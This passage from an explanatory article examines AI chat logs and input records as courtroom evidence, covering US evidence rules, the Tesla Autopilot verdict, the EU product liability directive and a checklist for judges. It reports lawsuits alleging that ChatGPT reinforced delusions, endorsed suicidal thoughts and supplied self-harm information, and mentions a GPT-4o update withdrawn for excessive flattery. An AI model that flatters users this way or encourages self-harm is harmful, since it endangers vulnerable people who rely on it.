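Police often find AI chats on a suspect's phone, without asking the AI company for them. These chats generally lack the protection given to conversations with a lawyer or doctor, though ComplexDiscovery notes that two courts reached opposite results on legal privilege and AI within a week of each other in 2026.

In these cases, lawyers and police used the chats as evidence of what a person thought or planned, so a transcript may be enough. But software can add text to a message in the user's role, as Anthropic does with some of its reminders. If a log doesn't mark who or what wrote each part, a prosecutor could attribute words to a defendant who never typed them.

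The full input matters more when someone sues over what the chatbot did. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as JCCP 5431 in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They argue that OpenAI designed it to please users and released it without enough safety testing.

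Austin quotes a lawyer who expects the plaintiffs to seek internal safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing, model documentation and messages about product plans. The list doesn't include system prompts, memory or model versions, but the plaintiffs would need all three to connect a general design to a particular conversation. In one lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide named the memory feature as part of the harmful design. To test such a claim, an expert would need the memories that ChatGPT added to each disputed input, not just the memories currently saved for the user.

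The model version matters for the same reason. OpenAI soon withdrew the update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, so an expert who tested a later version could find normal answers and wrongly conclude that the user got the same answers. OpenAI could also use these records in its defence, for example to show that the input contained an instruction to direct the user to a crisis line.

### What a Tesla recorded before a crash

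*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a recovered input can matter in a case involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator.

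The car packaged camera video with other sensor and control data from the crash, sent the file to Tesla within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla later located its own copy. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the file.

The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car's software had detected. They argued that it had detected the obstacle ahead but neither braked nor warned the driver. The records also supported part of Tesla's defence, because they showed the driver pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, the jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge let the verdict stand in February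 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The plaintiffs could recover the file because they had the computer. Someone harmed by a hosted chatbot has no such device to examine, and if the host and the application's developer have both deleted the input, an expert probably can't recover it. A log of where each copy went, kept after the copies are deleted, would at least help the court identify whom to ask.

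### Proving that a record is genuine

In a US federal court, whoever presents a record has to provide enough evidence that it is what they claim it is. For output from a computer system, Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person provide that evidence in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, usually by showing that its hash matches the original's. The party presenting the record has to notify the other side so that it can object.

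In the bank's case, an engineer could certify that the logging software accurately saves each finished request and that the court's copy has the same hash as the original. The judge could then admit the record without hearing from the engineer. But the certificate would cover only the request the bank sent. To prove what the model received, the bank would also need evidence from the host, such as a certificate describing how it changed the request or a signed statement from secure hardware.

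The hearsay rule is a separate obstacle. It generally excludes an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The rule applies only to people's statements, so it doesn't cover a log entry that software created automatically. An input record also contains messages that people wrote, but these are not hearsay if offered only to show what the model received. The furniture maker could use the fraudster's email in this way, even though its claim about new bank details was false. The bank's customer could use the message about the branch visit to show that the application had removed it, but would find it harder to use the message as proof that the visit took place.

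If the bank relies on the exception for routine business records, Rule 803(6)(E) lets the customer object that the source or method of preparation makes the record untrustworthy. A simulated debate in ComplexDiscovery opens with the claim that an agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense" and narrows it to the claim that the other side should be able to examine a log's design because people chose it. A company may have good technical reasons for recording one request in a hundred or storing only a hash of each prompt, but those choices also determine what anyone can later prove. As of the end of August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, no court order had squarely tested whether an agent's log was authentic.

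Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert witness, if the output would have to meet those standards had a person given it. The judge would ask whether the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and whether the system had applied those methods reliably. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. It was still unsettled at the end of August, and ComplexDiscovery expected the committee that drafts the rules to return to it in the autumn.

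The proposal probably wouldn't affect an ordinary input record much, because storing text doesn't require expert judgment. It could apply to an AI-written analysis of a log, such as the one METR used to review the Hugging Face transcripts. A party that wants to use such an analysis should keep its inputs too. According to ComplexDiscovery, a 2026 order against Shell treated prompts as discoverable, although the order was on hold pending review.

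After a court admits a record, the judge or jury must still decide how much weight to give it. A certified record could convince a judge that the bank's application sent the old policy, but not that the old policy caused the wrong answer. The replays described earlier could provide evidence that it did, if an expert can explain how often the answer changes by chance.

### The EU's new product liability rules

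The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could give injured people much better access to input records. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous rules still cover older products.

Under Article 9, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which for an AI system might mean a labelled reconstruction of the input instead of thousands of unexplained log entries.

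If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this presumption. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

The rules don't directly require anyone to create an input record. Article 9 covers evidence that a defendant has "at its disposal", so a company that deleted its inputs on schedule could argue that it had nothing to disclose. A claimant might then rely on the presumption for technically complex cases, but the outcome would be less certain. This is a weakness because a claim can generally arise up to ten years after a product goes on the market, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping high-risk logs is six months.

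The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property or personal data. It could cover a psychological injury like those alleged in the California cases, but it wouldn't cover the gym payment, the furniture maker's loss or, in most cases, a rejected job application.

### A checklist for a judge or expert

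These questions apply to any AI log offered as evidence, whichever side produced it.

| Question | What to do if nobody can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this what the user typed, what the application sent or what the model received? | Treat it as a transcript, not as the model's input |
| Does it contain the full system prompt, memories, retrieved passages and tool results? | Don't conclude that the model invented or ignored something |
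| Who or what wrote each part, including text in the user's role? | Don't attribute disputed words to the user without other evidence |
| Which model version answered, and with what settings? | Give little weight to tests on another version |
| Did any software shorten, summarise or redact the text? | Don't treat missing text as proof that the model never received it |
| Does the number of records match an independent count, such as the host's bill? | Ask for the host's list of calls before assuming that the log is complete |
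| Did an outsider receive a hash or timestamp before the dispute began? | Consider who could have edited the record, and compare it with other parties' copies |
| What has the company deleted since it could expect a claim, and why? | Order it to stop deleting, and consider whether the law allows an unfavourable presumption |
| Who chose the records for the court, and how? | Check a random sample against a separate source |
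| Does the disputed answer recur in replays, and which change to the input prevents it? | Accept the record as evidence of what was present, but not of what caused the answer |
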